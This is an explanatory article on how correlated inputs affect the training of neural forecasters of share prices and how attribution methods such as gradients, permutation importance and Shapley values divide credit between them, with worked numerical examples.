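# Correlated inputs and the explainability of neural forecasters

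## What correlated inputs are and what an explanation of a forecaster can mean

A forecaster is a model that predicts a future value of one series of numbers, the target, from past values of that series and usually of some others. Many newer forecasters are neural networks, which are trained by adjusting their internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit past data. Each variable the forecaster receives is an input. Statisticians often call an input a "covariate", and machine-learning researchers call it a "feature". Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026) point out in *CovNovBench* that "covariate" does not imply that the input causes anything, and neither does "feature".

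It is rarely possible to tell from a network's weights why it forecast a fall rather than a rise, so people who rely on forecasters usually want an explanation as well. The most common kind lists each input with a number for how much it contributed. These lists are hardest to interpret when the inputs move together, as they nearly always do in financial forecasting. If two inputs carry the same information, a network can rely on either one, and the explanation method has to divide the credit between them somehow.

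### A network that forecasts an oil company's share price

A network that forecasts tomorrow's closing price of an oil company's shares might have four inputs: the shares' past prices, the price of crude oil, a dollar index (the value of the US dollar against a basket of other currencies) and an energy-share index (the combined share price of many energy companies).

Real forecasters look much like this. Firouzjaee and Khalilian (2022), in *The Interpretability of LSTM Models for Predicting Oil Company Stocks*, trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) on the shares of BP, Total, Schlumberger and Cairn Energy. They used each company's daily prices, then added crude oil, gold or the dollar. Their LSTMs process a series one day at a time and carry a memory forward.

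Modellers add such inputs partly for economic reasons. An oil company sells oil, and the world market prices oil in dollars. The energy-share index may reflect news about the industry before the company's own share price does. The economic reason for including an input can differ between shares. *Cross-Sectional Heterogeneity in LSTM Networks for Financial Time Series* (2026), which covers companies across the S&P 500 index of large US firms, includes oil returns as a stand-in for production costs, but for an oil producer the same series is closer to a measure of revenue. The exchange-rate forecaster *EXFormer* (2025) uses a wider range of inputs: other currencies, US share indices, government bond yields, commodity indices and macroeconomic figures.

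The other reason is accuracy, where the evidence is mixed. Das, Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos-2, a network pretrained on a large and varied collection of series, on seven technology-heavy US shares and ten US Treasury interest rates. Forecasting related series together lowered the error for all seventeen. The average error fell from 8.4 to 7.1 percent for shares and from 12.3 to 5.0 percent for interest rates. The interest-rate figures are somewhat suspect because the error on the ten-year rate shrank about sixfold at horizons of one to three months, roughly as expected if the network had access to neighbouring rates during the forecast period itself. Mixing shares and interest rates made the forecasts slightly worse.

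Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, had less success with added inputs. They forecast the next day's S&P 500 close with five kinds of linear model, using a dollar index, a volatility index, interest rates and other inputs. The typical error was between 54.6 and 55.2 index points, compared with 53.2 for predicting that tomorrow's close will equal today's. So there can be a good economic reason to include an input that still adds nothing to a one-day forecast.

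### Correlation and redundancy

The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures the strength and direction of the linear relation between two series. It runs from −1 (they always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The figures below are invented percentage changes over four days.

| Day | Crude oil | Energy-share index | Dollar index | Company's share, next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
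| 1 | +2 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Correlated inputs are inputs that correlate with each other. Crude oil, for example, has a correlation of 0.8 with the energy index and −0.67 with the dollar. Such correlations cause the trouble with explanations. They are different from the correlation between an input and the target, which a modeller hopes is high. Here that correlation is 0.67 for crude oil, 0.67 for the energy index and exactly 0 for the dollar.

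An input's squared correlation with the target is the fraction of the target's variance (its spread around its average) that a straight-line forecast from that input accounts for. Crude oil and the energy index each account for 45 percent of the variance in the share on their own, but together they account for only 50 percent, because 40 of each input's 45 points overlap with the other's. This overlap is redundancy, meaning information about the target that two or more inputs have in common, so that one can replace another.

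A high correlation between two inputs suggests that one is redundant but doesn't prove it. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) showed this with small constructed examples in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, a standard reference on choosing inputs. If two inputs are perfectly correlated, the second adds nothing. If they are only similar, using both can still help, because averaging two noisy readings of the same thing cancels some of the noise. Guyon and Elisseeff also constructed an input that was useless on its own but useful in combination with others.

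The dollar in the table is an input of that last sort. On its own it explains none of the share's movement, but adding it to crude oil raises the explained fraction from 45 to 82 percent. On days 2 and 4, oil and the dollar moved in opposite directions and the share did not move, so a forecaster with both inputs can discount those oil movements. Four days of made-up numbers exaggerate the effect, but a modeller who discarded every input with no correlation to the target would have discarded the dollar.

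Market correlations also change over time, which a single coefficient doesn't show. Firouzjaee and Khalilian measured correlations of 0.37 between BP and crude oil over 2009 to 2021, −0.36 between crude oil and the dollar, and 0.87 between BP and Total. They then split about 2,000 trading days into 40-day windows and measured the correlations in each. BP's correlation with crude oil was above 0.5 in about 40 percent of the windows and below zero in more than a quarter. Its correlation with the dollar was −0.21 over the whole period but averaged +0.14 across the windows. Two inputs can therefore be nearly interchangeable in one part of the training data and hardly related in another.

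The US Energy Information Administration's page *What drives crude oil prices* gives reasons why oil prices may be correlated with share prices and the dollar. Oil and shares may both follow a third factor, such as expectations of economic growth. A weaker dollar makes oil cheaper for buyers abroad and so may raise demand, while higher oil prices widen the US trade deficit and may weaken the dollar. These influences vary in strength over time. Before 2007, oil prices showed only brief correlations with shares, bonds and currencies.

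Even a forecaster with a single input series has correlated inputs, because today's closing price is close to yesterday's and to the price the day before that. Firouzjaee and Khalilian found strong correlation between each share's price and its own values up to 40 days away, so they gave their networks 40 days of history. With the same window, the network in the running example receives 160 numbers, 40 from each of its four series, and most of them nearly duplicate another.

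The four prices that exchanges publish for each trading day (opening, high, low and closing) are even more strongly correlated. Sitaula and Opitz found correlations above 0.99 between every pair of them for the S&P 500 and kept only the closing price. Firouzjaee and Khalilian kept all four, so even their networks without oil, gold or the dollar had strongly correlated inputs. Their comparison is therefore between fewer and more such inputs.

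### Attribution

An attribution is a number for how much an input contributed to one prediction, or to a model's predictions on average. Three ways of computing it recur in the research on forecasters:

- A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when one input changes very slightly and all the others stay fixed.
- Permutation importance is the rise in the model's error when one input's values are shuffled, so that they no longer match the right days.
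- A Shapley value, an idea from game theory that the widely used software SHAP estimates, is an input's average contribution over all the orders in which one could add the inputs.

Shapley values come in two versions, which differ in how they fill in the inputs still missing when one is "added". The marginal version fills them in as if they were independent of the known inputs, while the conditional version uses values that are likely given the known inputs. If crude oil is up sharply and the energy index is missing, the marginal version may fill in an index that has collapsed, but the conditional version will mostly fill in one that has risen. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent.

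### Four meanings of "more explainable"

People who call one forecaster more explainable than another may have quite different things in mind, and correlated inputs affect them differently.

One is that the attribution is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the trained model computes. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, and that depends only on the model the bank actually uses. They trained a model of default risk on real loans, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and reset the top-ranked inputs to average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal Shapley values than when it came from conditional ones, which had spread credit to inputs that the model barely used. In another test,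 on a mortality model, body mass index received credit under the conditional version even though it was not one of the model's inputs.

Another meaning is that the attribution is stable, meaning it stays the same when someone retrains the model from another random start. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives an example of instability in a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, whose correlation is typically 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, income can rank as the most important input about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Each ranking may describe its own model accurately, but a lender who must tell applicants the main reason for a refusal would be giving one that depends on a random seed.

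Often, though, the reader wants to learn about the world more than about the model. An analyst who asks what moves BP's shares is looking for drivers, inputs whose change would change the target. Chen and colleagues tested a similar problem in biology. They took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of them, so they knew which genes mattered. Here the conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit among correlated inputs. This result is only partly encouraging, because conditional values reflect correlations in the data and nobody has a list of the true drivers of a share price to check them against. Pan and colleagues make a related point about current pretrained forecasters, which learn how series have behaved together, not what would happen if somebody intervened to change one of them.

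The last meaning concerns the person who reads the explanation. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure, and they distinguish it from attribution. A list of 160 correct attributions may not help a trader who has two minutes to read it. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, faced this problem with forecasts of electricity demand for a German grid operator. The history could include up to 48 weeks of hourly values, or about 8,000 numbers. They grouped it into four periods (the last day, the rest of the week, the three weeks before that, and everything earlier) and gave one attribution to each period and one each to temperature, sunshine and holidays. Engineers can compare these seven numbers with what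 they know about demand on a cold day or a Sunday.

Adding a single input can affect these kinds of explanation differently. Suppose the oil-share network starts with the share's own past, crude oil and the dollar as inputs, and its owners then add the energy-share index. The trader gains a separate attribution for the industry as a whole. A forecast fall that comes with a large negative entry there now looks different from one that comes from the company's own recent prices.

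Correlated inputs may make explanations less stable across training runs. In the four-day table, a forecaster that uses only crude oil and one that uses only the energy index explain the same 45 percent of the share's movement. If one training run ends near the first forecaster and the next ends near the second, a faithful attribution will rank crude oil first after one run and the index first after the other. The trader's new entry then depends partly on chance differences between runs.

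The index could mislead an analyst who wants to know about the world, even if every run gave the same attributions. It rises and falls with crude oil and may include the company's own shares, so a large attribution to it is poor evidence that it is a driver. The attribution to crude oil may also shrink sharply once some of the credit goes to the index, although the company depends on the oil price just as much as before.

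## How training divides weight among inputs that carry the same information

Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to lower the error. When two inputs carry the same information, many settings of the weights predict equally well. The setting that training reaches depends on things unrelated to the market, such as the random start and the units of measurement. A linear model with two inputs is enough to work out most of these effects exactly.

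### Two identical inputs

Suppose a data supplier delivers the crude oil series twice under different names, x1 and x2, and a forecaster predicts w1x1 + w2x2. Both series are standardised to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the target equals x1. Since x1 and x2 are identical, the forecast is (w1 + w2)x1, and every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 1 predicts the target exactly, including (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and (5, −4).

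The loss, half the mean squared error, is ½(1 − w1 − w2)². Its derivative with respect to either weight is −(1 − w1 − w2), so each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to both. Training therefore brings w1 + w2 to 1 without changing w1 − w2.

If the weights start at (0.3, −0.1), their difference is 0.4, so training ends at (0.7, 0.3). If they start at (−0.3, 0.2), their difference is −0.5, and training ends at (0.25, 0.75). The two forecasters make the same forecasts, but the first relies mostly on x1 and the second mostly on x2. This difference in weights comes only from the random start, and neither more data nor longer training would remove it.

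### The first layer of a network

The argument carries over to networks because each unit in a network's first layer also computes a weighted sum of the inputs, which it then passes through a nonlinear function. The slope of the error with respect to a first-layer weight is the value of the input multiplied by how strongly the error depends on that unit's sum. If two inputs are identical, the slopes for their weights in any given unit are therefore equal on every training example. Plain gradient descent then never changes the difference between those weights, however many layers follow.

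Each unit of an LSTM computes four weighted sums, three to control its memory and one to produce candidate content for it, and uses the same weights on every day of the window. The slope is the sum of the same kind of product over those days, so identical inputs still have identical slopes.

Many modellers use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large its recent slopes have been. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full formula, which takes only the weight's own past slopes as data, so two weights with identical slopes still change by the same amount.

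*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) presents a result that covers many redundant inputs at once. It studies two-layer classifiers with ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the training data never vary in some direction, training does not change the first-layer weights in that direction. For two identical inputs, this is the direction in which one copy rises and the other falls. The trained network can remain quite sensitive to such changes, although no training example contained one. For a network with 160 inputs, 80 of them duplicates, and half of its units active, the paper's bound implies that the gradient in the directions without variation is at least 0.35, with a probability above 99 percent.

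The difference between first-layer weights stays fixed during training, but the prediction's sensitivity to an input also depends on the later layers, which multiply those weights by factors that change. This matters for explanations because the balance between two copies can drift as the network learns. Smaller starting weights leave less of the random difference in the final network, and Melamed and colleagues proved that they also reduce the leftover sensitivity.

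### Near-copies and early stopping

Crude oil and an energy-share index are not identical, so there is usually a best way to divide the weight between them. The trouble is that training may take very long to find it. Suppose the target still equals x1, but x2 is now a different standardised series whose correlation with x1 is 0.95. The best weights are (1, 0). Write s for the sum of the weights and d for their difference. With small steps, gradient descent changes them as follows:

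- s grows at the rate (1 + ρ)(1 − s), which is 1.95(1 − s)
- d grows at the rate (1 − ρ)(1 − d), which is 0.05(1 − d)

Both end at 1, but training learns the sum 39 times faster than the difference. Only days on which the two series part company carry evidence about the difference, and with ρ = 0.95 they never part by much. From a start at zero, the weights develop like this (time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size):

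| Time | w1 | w2 | Target variance still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.3% |
| 78 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001% |

At time 2 the forecaster is nearly perfect, yet 45 percent of its weight is on an input that has no effect on the target. Modellers commonly stop training when the error on held-out data no longer improves, so they could easily stop here. They are even more likely to do so with real share prices. If the inputs can explain only 5 percent of the target's variance, the improvement remaining after time 2 is about 0.1 percent of that variance.

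Training to the end doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the best fit to a finite sample is uncertain. With 1,000 independent days of data and inputs that explain 5 percent of the variance, the standard error is about 0.14 for the fitted sum and about 0.87 for the fitted difference, whose true value is 1. Early stopping predictably pulls the weights towards equal shares, and full training replaces that bias with a large random error.

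The same arithmetic applies to a single price series and its past values. If today's close and yesterday's have a correlation of 0.99, training learns their sum 199 times as fast as their difference, which reflects the daily price change. The no-change forecast that Sitaula and Opitz found hard to beat puts a weight of 1 on today's close and 0 on yesterday's. If a linear forecaster's target is today's close, its weights start at zero, and training stops at time 2, it instead puts about 0.50 on today's close and 0.48 on yesterday's.

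### Weight decay, L1 penalties and dropout

Modellers often add a penalty on large weights to the error, mainly to stop a network from fitting noise. Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Among the pairs of weights that fit identical inputs perfectly, the sum of squares is 1 for (1, 0), 0.58 for (0.7, 0.3) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so the penalty favours equal weights. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) proved for linear models that every strictly convex penalty gives identical inputs equal weights. (A penalty is strictly convex if its value at the average of any two different weight settings is less than the average of its values at those settings.) They also proved that for near-copies with weights of the same sign, the largest possible gap between the weights shrinks in proportion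 to √(2(1 − ρ)).

Weight decay eventually gives two identical inputs equal weights, but ordinary training may end long before then. Each step multiplies the difference between the two weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, 100,000 steps remove only about 10 percent of the starting difference.

Weight decay can also do harm when inputs are near-copies. In the example with ρ = 0.95, a penalty with λ = 0.05 lowers the best sum of the weights from 1 to 0.975, which hardly matters for accuracy. But it also halves the best difference between them, so the weights become (0.74, 0.24) even after unlimited training on unlimited data. This division is stable across retraining, but it still gives weight to an input that plays no part in producing the target.

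An L1 penalty, used in the lasso, depends on the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares. For two identical inputs, the penalty is the same for weights of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), so there is no unique solution, as Zou and Hastie also proved. Gradient descent doesn't move the weights toward any particular split, because the penalty subtracts the same amount from both weights as long as both are positive, which again leaves their difference unchanged.

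When several inputs are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and small sampling differences can decide which one it keeps. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and of 0.30 and 0.28 with the target. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 gives weights of (0.20, 0), while weight decay of the same strength gives about (0.21, 0.07). If the two correlations with the target are swapped, the lasso drops the other input. Over 250 independent trading days, the standard error of the difference between two such correlations is about 0.02, so a reversal from one year to the next would not be surprising. Zou and Hastie designed their elastic net, which combines the two penalties, partly so that correlated inputs would enter or leave a model together.

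Input dropout acts like weight decay, but its effect is usually stronger. It sets each input to zero with probability p on each training example and multiplies the remaining inputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep their average unchanged. If a forecaster relies on only one of two identical inputs, dropping that input removes the whole signal, but dropping it removes only half if the forecaster relies equally on both. For a linear model with standardised inputs, the expected error equals the ordinary error plus a squared penalty on the weights with λ = p/(1 − p). Dropping a fifth of the inputs therefore gives λ = 0.25, thousands of times the weight decay in the example above, and two identical inputs each end up with a weight of 0.44. This equivalence is only approximate in a nonlinear network.

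### Units and numbers of copies

When two inputs carry the same information, the one with larger numbers gets more of the credit. Suppose x2 is the same series as x1 with every value doubled. The slope for w2 is then twice the slope for w1, so if both weights start at zero, w2 grows to twice the size of w1. Because w2 also multiplies values twice as large, x2 contributes four times as much to the forecast as x1 and gets 80 percent of the credit. In general, the ratio of the contributions is the square of the ratio of the scales, so the price of oil in cents would get 10,000 times the credit of the same price in dollars.

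Adam reduces the imbalance. It divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's gradients, so both weights grow equally and the doubled copy provides two thirds of the combined contribution. With weight decay, the doubled copy's share is again 80 percent. An L1 penalty assigns the entire contribution to the doubled copy, because a smaller weight on that copy produces the same output.

Standardising the inputs removes this effect, but not the effect of having several copies. When four standardised copies of a series and a fifth input carry the same information, the four copies together take 80 percent, as would one copy with its numbers doubled. In networks like Firouzjaee and Khalilian's, a company's four daily prices would have this advantage over the single oil, gold or dollar series wherever both carried the same information, at least if the starting weights were small.

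### The Rashomon set

All these training choices select from a set of models that predict about equally well. Statisticians call it the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2019) defines it as all models of a given kind whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best one, where ε is a small number such as 0.05. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead includes models whose error is at most a fixed amount above that of a chosen reference model, which could be a rule already in use.

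For a linear model with two identical inputs, the set of near-optimal weights contains the line w1 + w2 = 1 and a narrow band around it. For near-copies, the set is a long ellipse, which at ρ = 0.95 extends about six times as far along the difference of the weights as along their sum. The ellipse is large when the data are noisy. For example, if x1 can explain 5 percent of a target's variance and x2 matters only through its correlation of 0.95 with x1, a forecaster that uses x2 alone has a mean squared error half a percent above the minimum.

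Even a moderate correlation between two inputs can let a good model leave one out. Dong and Rudin study linear models with two inputs whose correlations with the target are 0.4 and 0.5, and they count a model as good if its error is within 5 percent of the best model's. When the inputs are uncorrelated, leaving out the weaker one raises the error by 27 percent, so every good model uses it. When the correlation between the inputs is 0.5, leaving out the weaker one raises the error by only 4 percent. By Dong and Rudin's formula, the weaker input's permutation importance in the best model also falls from 0.32 to 0.08, although its correlation with the target is still 0.4.

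One use of the set is to count how many good models include each input, as *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) does for linear models restricted to a few inputs. An input that nearly all of them include is hard to do without, while one that only some include may have a correlated replacement. A single training run cannot show this because it returns only one model from the set.

### Which redundant feature deep networks rely on

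In most applications, redundant information appears in different forms rather than as exact copies, and one form may be easier to extract from the raw inputs than another. Several groups have tested how this affects deep networks. Their experiments mostly use images and classification, so they apply to forecasters only by analogy.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two standard image networks on pictures in which two properties, such as colour and shape, identified the correct class equally well. They then tested how accurately a simple linear model could read each property from the network's internal activity. Colour was always easier to read than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The order was the same in untrained networks. When colour and shape both identified the class, shape was harder to read from some layers after training than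 before.

Even if a property can be read from a network, the output may not depend on it, so in another experiment Hermann and Lampinen measured reliance directly by making one feature uninformative at test time. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each string carried a feature that a linear model could extract, and the other half carried one that required a nonlinear combination. The network relied more on the easier feature even when that feature matched the label only 80 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the harder one.

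The effect of scale also appears in deep networks. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) built inputs from two features and amplified one of them, which it treats as equivalent to copying that feature. When both features were 90 percent predictive, networks relied on the amplified one more than the best possible classifier would. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other. The bias was larger in deeper networks.

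Linear models showed almost none of this bias because each of the two features in this experiment also carried information of its own. There was therefore a single best set of weights, which a linear model can reach whatever the scale. The doubled copy took 80 percent of the credit because exact copies have no best division of weight, so scale and starting point determine the division. Correlated market inputs lie between these cases, and both sources of bias are likely to affect a nonlinear forecaster. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) adds that a misleading feature becomes more available to a network as its correlation with the true label rises.

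*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named a further mechanism in classifiers, gradient starvation. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, an error measure under which an example stops influencing the weights once the network classifies it correctly with high confidence. If a quickly learned feature is enough for that, the network gets little signal for learning the others. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images of digits whose colour matched the label in 80 or 90 percent of cases. When they tested it with the relation reversed, so that colour matched in only 10 percent of cases, accuracy was 23.7 percent, far worse than guessing. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on large outputs raised accuracy to 68.4 percent, out of a possible 75. The network still learned colour but also learned the digits' shapes. However,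 they tuned the penalty using the reversed images, which a modeller would not normally have.

A network that forecasts whether a share will rise or fall is a classifier, so starvation could affect it. Networks that forecast the price itself usually train on squared error. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of squared error found that training proceeds independently along separate directions, at least in simplified networks. In the example with ρ = 0.95, the difference between the weights likewise keeps growing at its own slow rate after the sum has reached its final value. Starvation would be worse than slow learning, because the signal for the second direction itself fades.

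The evidence on whether Adam helps is mixed. Vasudeva and colleagues added a coloured patch to images of digits and swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 86 percent after training with Adam and 66.6 percent with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step. In a harder test, each image combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit agreed with the label 95 percent of the time. Accuracy in the worst group of test images was 14 percent with Adam and under 1 percent with stochastic gradient descent, so both methods left the network relying heavily on the digit. In a two-dimensional example by Pezeshki and colleagues, switching to Adam did not make the network use the neglected feature, and neither did weight decay, dropout or longer training.

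The amount of training data also affects which input a network relies on. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, in which a complicated feature is worth using only if it shortens that description by more than its own description adds. This theory predicts abrupt switches from one feature to another as the dataset grows. Trained networks made the same transitions, but gradually. A forecaster retrained every year on a longer history could likewise shift its weight from one correlated input to another, even if the market still worked the same way.

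## How attribution methods divide credit between correlated inputs

After training, an attribution method divides the credit for each forecast among the inputs, and methods can disagree sharply when inputs are correlated. A simple forecaster with two inputs is enough to compare them. The inputs are x1 (the change in the price of crude oil) and x2 (the change in an energy-share index), but the forecaster uses only x1, so f(x1, x2) = x1. Both inputs are standardised, and their correlation ρ is 0.9. The target also equals x1, so the forecasts are perfect. On the day being explained, both inputs are one standard deviation above average, so x1 = x2 = 1 and the forecast is 1.

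### Gradient methods

The gradient for input i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi. In the example, it is 1 for oil and 0 for the index on every day. A gradient depends on the input's units, so measuring the oil price in cents instead of dollars divides its gradient by 100.

Input times gradient, xi × ∂f/∂xi, removes that dependence and again gives 1 and 0. It implicitly compares the day with one on which every input is zero. For standardised inputs, zero is the average, but for raw prices it may be meaningless. If a forecaster puts a weight of 1 on the oil price in dollars, a price of $80 gets a credit of 80, even if that is only $10 above average. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give a similar example in which a person's sex gets a credit of either 0 or −10, depending only on which sex is coded as zero.

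Integrated gradients make the comparison explicit. The modeller chooses a baseline b, such as the average day, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to the day in question:

credit to input i = (xi − bi) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula reduces to the input's weight times its distance from the baseline. With the average day as the baseline, this also gives 1 for oil and 0 for the index.

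The baseline matters more when inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey work through f = x1x2 at x1 = x2 = 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Each attribution is correct for its baseline. If the inputs were exact copies, however, the second attribution would rely on a baseline that could never occur.

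### Permutation importance and removal with retraining

These methods measure how much an input matters for accuracy over the whole dataset, so they don't explain the forecast for a single day. Shuffling oil in the example raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, because the difference between two unrelated standardised values has a variance of 2. Shuffling the index leaves the error unchanged. More generally, if a linear forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with its standardised inputs, shuffling an input of weight w raises the mean squared error by 2w².

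Removal with retraining withholds an input, trains a new forecaster on the rest and records the rise in error. Without oil, the best forecast is 0.9x2, which leaves 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 of the target's variance unexplained, so oil gets a credit of only 0.19. Removing the index does not change the error. Oil's credit correctly measures how hard oil is to replace, but it describes the original forecaster poorly, because that model's forecasts came entirely from oil. In their survey, Chen and colleagues make this objection to explanations based on separately trained models.

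### Shapley values

For a Shapley value, one first has to define v(S), the forecast when only the inputs in a set S are known. With n inputs, the value for input i is

φi = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S without i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. With two inputs, each comes first in half of the orders.

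A network can't run with inputs missing, so v(S) has to fill them in. Marginal values use E[f(xS, Xrest)], with the missing inputs drawn from all days, and conditional values use E[f(X) | XS = xS], with only the days that match the known inputs. In the example this makes a difference when only the index is known:

| Known inputs | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Oil | 1 | 1 |
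| Index | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When the index is one standard deviation above average, oil is expected to be about 0.9 above its own average, so the conditional version's expected forecast is 0.9. The index therefore adds 0.9 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, an average of 0.45. Oil adds 1 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, an average of 0.55.

For other days, the marginal values are x1 for oil and 0 for the index, and the conditional values are x1 − ρx2/2 and ρx2/2. The conditional formula assumes that the average of x1 given x2 is ρx2, as it is for jointly normal inputs. The conditional values can look odd. On a day when oil is average and the index is up by 1, the forecast is average, but the conditional values are −0.45 for oil and +0.45 for the index. When oil is up by 1 and the index is down by 1, they are +1.45 and −0.45.

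*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the general formula for a linear model with weights β1 and β2. The first input's conditional value is β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2), and swapping the subscripts gives the second's. If the weights are 2 and 3 and both inputs equal 1 on a given day, a correlation of 0.9 makes the credits 2.45 and 2.55, so correlation evens out the credit even when the model uses both inputs.

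The results for the original example are:

| Method | Credit to oil (used) | Credit to index (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the average day | 1 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| Removal with retraining | 0.19 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 |

### How copies dilute credit

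When a forecaster does use its correlated inputs, splitting the credit between them can hide the importance of the driver they represent. Suppose a driver of weight 1 enters a linear forecaster as three identical copies, and training has divided the weight evenly. When the driver is one standard deviation above average, each copy has a marginal Shapley value of 0.33. An unrelated input with a weight of 0.4 gets 0.40 when it is one standard deviation above its own average, so it ranks above all three copies, although the driver matters two and a half times as much. Gradients and integrated gradients produce the same ranking.

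Permutation importance dilutes credit more strongly because it depends on the square of the weight. Each of k equal copies has a weight of 1/k, so shuffling one of them raises the squared error by 2/k². Shuffling all the copies in the same order raises it by 2. With three copies, each has an importance of 0.22, compared with 0.32 for the unrelated input. A 40-day window of a single price series can hold 40 near-copies. If a weight of 1 were spread evenly over 40 exact copies, each would have an importance of 0.00125, less than 1/250 of the unrelated input's.

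The Shapley values of the copies sum to the driver's full credit of 1, but their permutation importances, at 2/k² for each of k copies, sum to only 2/k. For the 40 copies that is 0.05, still far below 0.32. A modeller who suspects dilution therefore has to shuffle the copies together.

Removal with retraining can understate importance even more. Removing one exact copy of an input doesn't reduce accuracy, because the retrained forecaster can move its weight to another copy. This holds for each copy in turn, so every copy can get an importance of zero even when the driver they all record explains the whole target.

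Conditional Shapley values give exact copies equal credit however the network divides its weight among them. But they dilute credit in another way, because copies of one input reduce the credit of a different input. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive formulas for how credit changes when a dataset with two inputs gains an exact copy of one of them. When the formulas are applied to the forecaster f = x1, a second copy of the unused index lowers oil's credit from 0.55 to 0.40, and each copy gets 0.30. With nine copies, oil gets 0.19, even though the forecaster hasn't changed and uses none of the copies.

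Oil's credit falls because oil is now less likely to come first in a random order, and it adds only 0.1 once any copy of the index is known. Conditional values therefore depend on which variables someone chooses to count as inputs. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could produce different numbers as a result. Chen and colleagues saw the effect in their mortality model. When they added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the list of inputs, the relative importance of the others fell.

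### Input combinations that never occur

Computing marginal Shapley values involves running the network on combinations of inputs that may never have occurred, such as a very high oil price with a very low energy index, because the method ignores the relation between inputs. Permutation importance also creates such combinations when it shuffles one input and leaves the others in place.

Shuffling often produces such combinations. With ρ = 0.9, the gap between the two standardised inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.45 on real days. If the inputs are normally distributed, the gap exceeds three times that amount on about 0.3 percent of real days, but on about a third of days after shuffling.

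Some of these combinations are impossible, not just unlikely. If a forecaster takes each day's high and low prices as separate inputs, shuffling can create a day whose high is below its low. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an input that is the product of two others. Replacing the product while keeping the other two inputs almost always breaks that relation. A forecaster that receives two prices and their ratio would have the same problem.

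For a linear model this is harmless because its weights are the same everywhere. But a neural network was not trained on such combinations, and its outputs there may depend on its random starting weights or other details of training. Kumar and colleagues cite Hooker and Mentch's 2019 demonstration that permutation-based importance can depend heavily on how a model extrapolates. In that case, an explanation of today's forecast partly reflects the network's outputs for days that cannot happen.

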